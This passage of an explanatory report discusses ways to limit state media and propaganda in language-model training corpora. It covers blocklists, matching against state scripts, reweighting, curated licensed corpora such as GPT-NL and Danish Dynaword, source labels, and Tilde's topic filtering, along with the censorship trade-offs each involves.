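The losses are largest in languages that already have little text. A Uyghur corpus would lose a tenth of its pages, and 8.2% of the remaining pages would still come from state media, because about 41% of Uyghur state media pages have no control label. A Bosnian corpus, which probably includes a lot of mislabelled Serbian, would lose another 4.5%, or almost a million pages.

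The list would also remove outlets that many builders would want to keep. Its "controlled" label covers Al Jazeera and, since 2025, the American broadcasters, including Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. In a Turkmen or Belarusian corpus, a builder could delete some of the few pages that criticise the government. Checking the list by hand would prevent this, but the builder would then have to decide which governments' outlets are acceptable.

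Much of the deleted text, such as weather reports, sport and local news, would be unrelated to politics. Li and colleagues cite research showing that governments mix political messages with entertainment to reach more people, so the outlets publish the harmless articles partly to draw an audience. These articles are still useful for training, since they are usually well edited and may be the only reports about a district or a local football club. In the corpus of Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung text from Vietnam, blocking the state radio broadcaster would remove more than four fifths of the text. A builder could reduce the loss by classifying the listed outlets' pages by topic and dropping only the political ones.

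The main problem with a site blocklist in Chinese is that it would miss most documents with state wording, because they are on other sites. Blocking every known government and news site would remove 7.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents but lower the share with state wording only from 1.64% to about 1.56%.

### Searching for the script instead

Corpus builders could filter out state wording with the method that Waight and colleagues used to find it. Deleting every matching document would remove only a small share of the Chinese part of CulturaX, but up to 24% of the documents that mention a particular leader or institution.

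Some of these documents quote the state without agreeing with it. Waight and colleagues note that news outlets outside China may quote scripted articles. Under their cut-off, a short article that attacks an official statement could match just by quoting a few sentences of it. Deleting only the copied passage would keep the criticism, and would also suit pages that combine several unrelated items. However, the filter can't catch a paraphrase, and a lower cut-off would remove more documents that match only by coincidence.

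The builder also needs a collection of scripts to search for. Researchers have identified hundreds of thousands of scripted Chinese articles, but few other countries have a similar collection. A builder elsewhere could look for identical text that many newspapers print on the same day. This search would also find ordinary news agency reports, so someone would still have to work out who wrote each text.

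In the training experiment on Llama 2, even the copy trained on web text with almost no state wording became more favourable to China. This suggests that such a filter wouldn't make Chinese web text neutral towards the government. To measure how much the filter helps, the researchers would need to train another copy on the same web text without filtering.

Removing such text before training is probably easier than undoing its influence afterwards. Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that erasing the effect of particular training documents tends to damage a model. They also point out that companies could hide the differences between a model's answers in different languages, for example by internally translating every question. Users would then get more consistent answers, but the influence of state media would remain.

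### Showing some text less often

Reweighting keeps the text but changes how often the model trains on it. To reduce the share of controlled outlets in Uyghur from 10.4% to 5%, a builder would show the model each of their pages about 0.45 times as often as other pages. The model could still learn vocabulary and local facts from the outlets' pages. But to keep the total amount of training text the same, the builder would have to repeat the other pages more often, along with any slant they have.

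A builder could also use reweighting to limit scripted news, by keeping the matching documents but not giving them the extra repetition that FineWeb-2's pipeline gives to some widely copied text.

The Dutch GPT-NL team assesses every source for offensive language, personal information and poor quality, and generally repeats high-risk sources less often, according to *GPT-NL Public Corpus*. Builders could also assess whether a government controls each source, but no study has established how much a given reduction in state media changes a model's answers, so they would have to choose the size of the reduction without evidence.

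### Corpora built from chosen sources

Builders can also start with an empty corpus and add only sources they have chosen. One example is GPT-NL, a project led by the Dutch research organisation TNO with funding from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The project's public corpus, released in April 2026, has 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion of other languages (mainly German and Danish) and 232 billion of code.

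Danish Dynaword is much smaller, with 4.8 billion tokens. According to Center for Humanities Computing's *Danish Dynaword*, three universities and the Alexandra Institute, a research organisation, jointly develop and continue to update it. Both teams chose their sources mainly by licence, not by politics, but the resulting corpora are very different from a web corpus.

| Type of text | GPT-NL's Dutch tokens (%) | Danish Dynaword (%) |
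|---|---|---|
| Government, law, courts and parliaments | 68 | 67 |
| Books and historical archives | 11 | 15 |
| Machine-translated speech and sentences made from a database | 21 | 0 |
| Discussion forum | 0 | 8 |
| Film subtitles | 0 | 6 |
| News, apart from old newspapers in the archives | 0 | 1 |
| Other | under 1 | 3 |

GPT-NL's largest source is municipal council documents, which make up 39% of the Dutch text. The team accepts only material that is in the public domain or has a licence that allows any use and requires at most a credit to the author. This excludes Wikipedia, whose licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms, and nearly all of the web. The team and its partners found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens on pages with a Creative Commons licence, but only 37 million words in all languages remained after they checked the licences strictly.

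Dynaword also accepts licences like Wikipedia's. Enevoldsen and colleagues require a licence that others can trace, so the record for *Alice in Wonderland* has to say that its author died in 1898, not just that the book is in the public domain. Legal text makes up 47% of the corpus, and they acknowledge that their rules favour it over social media.

A corpus of official records contains almost no foreign propaganda and little anonymous abuse. Parliamentary records include both government and opposition speeches and identify the speakers. Court rulings usually include both sides' arguments. But ordinary people appear mostly when an institution deals with them, and in the institution's wording. A model can learn from council minutes that residents objected to a new road, but not how they talked about it among themselves.

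The other sources also contain particular viewpoints. The Dutch archive texts are at least 100 years old and include a lot of harmful content, which the GPT-NL team kept for its historical value. About 17% of the corpus's Dutch text is YouTube transcripts machine-translated from English and Spanish. These add many different speakers, but few are likely to describe life in the Netherlands.

How well this approach works also depends on the country. Danish and Dutch public documents come from states with opposition parties and independent courts. A builder who followed the same rules in Turkmenistan would fill the corpus with the government's account of events. Even a corpus of Uyghur documents from selected Chinese websites was 85% government text.

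Licensed news can fill some of the gaps. The full GPT-NL training corpus includes about 25 billion more Dutch tokens from the country's news publishers and other partners, which would be about two fifths of its Dutch text. Many independent publishers now block crawlers, so an agreement may be the only way to include their articles. However, the team publishes only descriptions of this material, and other builders can't reuse it.

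Text chosen this way can teach a model Danish. Enevoldsen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on Dynaword and on the older Danish Gigaword Corpus. The Dynaword models predicted new Danish text better, with perplexity 26% lower on average, or 18% lower when both corpora were the same size. In a separate test, the researchers continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 1B on Dynaword. Its score on questions from Danish citizenship tests fell from 41% to 36%, though the drop could be due to chance. They didn't measure political slant in the models' answers.

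### Telling the model where a text comes from

With source labels, a builder can keep state media in the corpus without mixing it anonymously with everything else. The builder puts a label, such as the web address, in front of each document during pretraining. Without labels, a model learns one overall distribution of text *x* from all sources *r*:

$$P(x)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(x\mid r)$$

With source labels, a model can learn each *P*(*x* | *r*) separately. A developer can then ask the model for text that resembles a particular source, or compare how different countries' outlets would continue the same sentence.

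Source labels could help with a problem raised by Waight and colleagues, who argue that language models launder official rhetoric by separating it from its source. A reader who knows that a claim comes from a party newspaper can discount it, but a chatbot may present the same claim as neutral information. A model trained with labels could learn to associate the claim with the newspaper, though it wouldn't necessarily mention this in an answer.

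The research on labels so far is about efficiency and local knowledge. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learn more from the same amount of text when each document comes with its web address. Topic labels written by another model worked almost as well, scoring 0.1 points lower on average. The paper suggests that the model may learn which sources are useful and give them more weight, or may just organise what it learns better. If the first explanation is right, the model could also give more weight to a state agency whose articles are factual and well written.

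Web addresses often reveal the country too. *MAPLE* (2026), which studies questions whose answers depend on the place, found a country code in 42.7% of the addresses in its global training corpus. Adding other information about the source worked no better than the address alone. For the remaining 57.3%, a builder would need another way to identify the country, such as a list of outlets.

Chinese is again a difficult case, because a state script copied onto a machine manufacturer's website would carry the manufacturer's web address, which doesn't reveal the state source. A builder could match pages against known scripts and add a second label for state wording. This would avoid deleting articles by critics who quote the state, though it would mislabel them.

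GPT-NL's records would make labelling fairly easy. In *System Architecture Document* (2025), de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues describe a pipeline that processes each source as a separate collection and records where the text came from and why the team kept or excluded it. A builder who merges everything into one file at the start can't recover this information.

### National models that filter foreign propaganda

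The Latvian company Tilde has documented one of the few attempts to remove another country's propaganda from a model's pretraining data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for 34 European languages. The team first examined the 300 most common web domains in each language and removed those that were unsafe or low-quality. They also used block lists of sites linked to propaganda, citing the work of Latvia's media regulator, which restricts access to such sites.

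The remaining Russian text still included strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. Bergmanis and colleagues therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds topics from words that tend to occur together. They removed every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, or roughly 4 billion tokens if those documents were of average length.

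A topic filter catches propaganda on sites that no list includes, but it removes documents regardless of which side they take. It could remove an exiled journalist's report on the war and a Russian historian's essay about Stalin's camps, along with most Russian text supporting gay rights, which Russian censorship also suppresses. The model can still learn about these subjects from text in other languages, which may be what the developers wanted, but its training data will contain little about how Russian speakers disagree among themselves.

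Tilde also reweighted languages. The corpus has almost eight times as much Russian as Latvian. Tilde reduced this to 3.4 times by repeating the Latvian text, and sampled languages evenly in the first 7.5% and last 25% of training. It did this to improve quality in small languages, but text seen late in training tends to have more influence, so the schedule probably also reduced the effect of the Russian text. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, and it did well for its size. These tests don't measure whether filtering or reweighting changed the model's answers about Russia or Ukraine.

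Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Adapting a foreign model takes much less, but the builders then control only the text they add. Whatever the base model learned from the Russian or Chinese web remains, and the builders usually can't find out what that was.

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three models adapted from it: Lapa, oriented towards Ukraine; Saiga, oriented towards Russia; and MamayLM, which the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built for Ukrainian. They asked each model in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed narratives about the war in Ukraine, including the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and the denial of the killings at Bucha. In one format, the model had to divide 100% probability between two opposing positions.

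The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the composition of the training text, the languages it covers and the format of the question matter more than which country a model is meant for. Possibly, training on Ukrainian text does little to change a model's answers in Russian, or even weakens what the base model had learned about handling such claims. The study covers only a few models and ten narratives, so it can't establish that national adaptation generally backfires, but it shows that developers need to test an adapted model in the language of the propaganda as well as in their own.

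### Who decides what to leave out?

A corpus builder who removes text because of its politics risks being accused of censorship. Tilde's topic filter and China's rules for training data have opposite political aims, but both can remove whole subjects along with the unwanted opinions. A government that wanted less discussion of the war could use the same topic list that a builder wrote to filter out war propaganda.

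The usual defence of filtering state media is that every corpus is already a selection. Because of licence rules, GPT-NL's corpus has 14 billion tokens of council documents and no Wikipedia. Public broadcasters dropped out of recent English crawls because they blocked crawlers, while most state-controlled outlets remained. Leaving state media unfiltered isn't neutral either, because its share of the corpus then depends on which governments publish most and which publishers refuse crawlers.

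This reply shows that builders can't avoid selecting text, but it doesn't justify every selection. Filtering differs most from state censorship in that filtered pages stay online, where people can read them and other builders can use them. That difference matters less when a country has only one model in its language, when the government both funds the model and supplies the list of banned sites, or when users can't find out what the builders removed.

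Builders who borrow a list accept its compilers' judgements. A media regulator's list reflects national law and security policy. State Media Monitor applies the same criteria everywhere, but a builder who updated to the 2025 edition of its list would have started blocking Voice of America without deciding to. Li and colleagues hope that builders will take editorial control into account, but they decline to judge whether any outlet is truthful. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to discredit media they oppose.

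These disagreements are a good reason to publish source lists. Dynaword has numbered versions and a log of changes, so anyone can see when a source is removed. GPT-NL publishes a risk level for every public collection. With a full list of blocked domains, a Belarusian journalist could find out that a filter had removed an exile newspaper, and another builder could put it back.

Openness also creates risks. An outlet that finds itself on a public blocklist can move to a new domain. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that large changes from outside contributors to a corpus are hard to review, which makes it easier for someone to slip in harmful text. A builder could reduce the first problem by collecting the text first and publishing the list with the model. Other researchers could then train a matching model with the blocked pages restored and measure the filter's effect.
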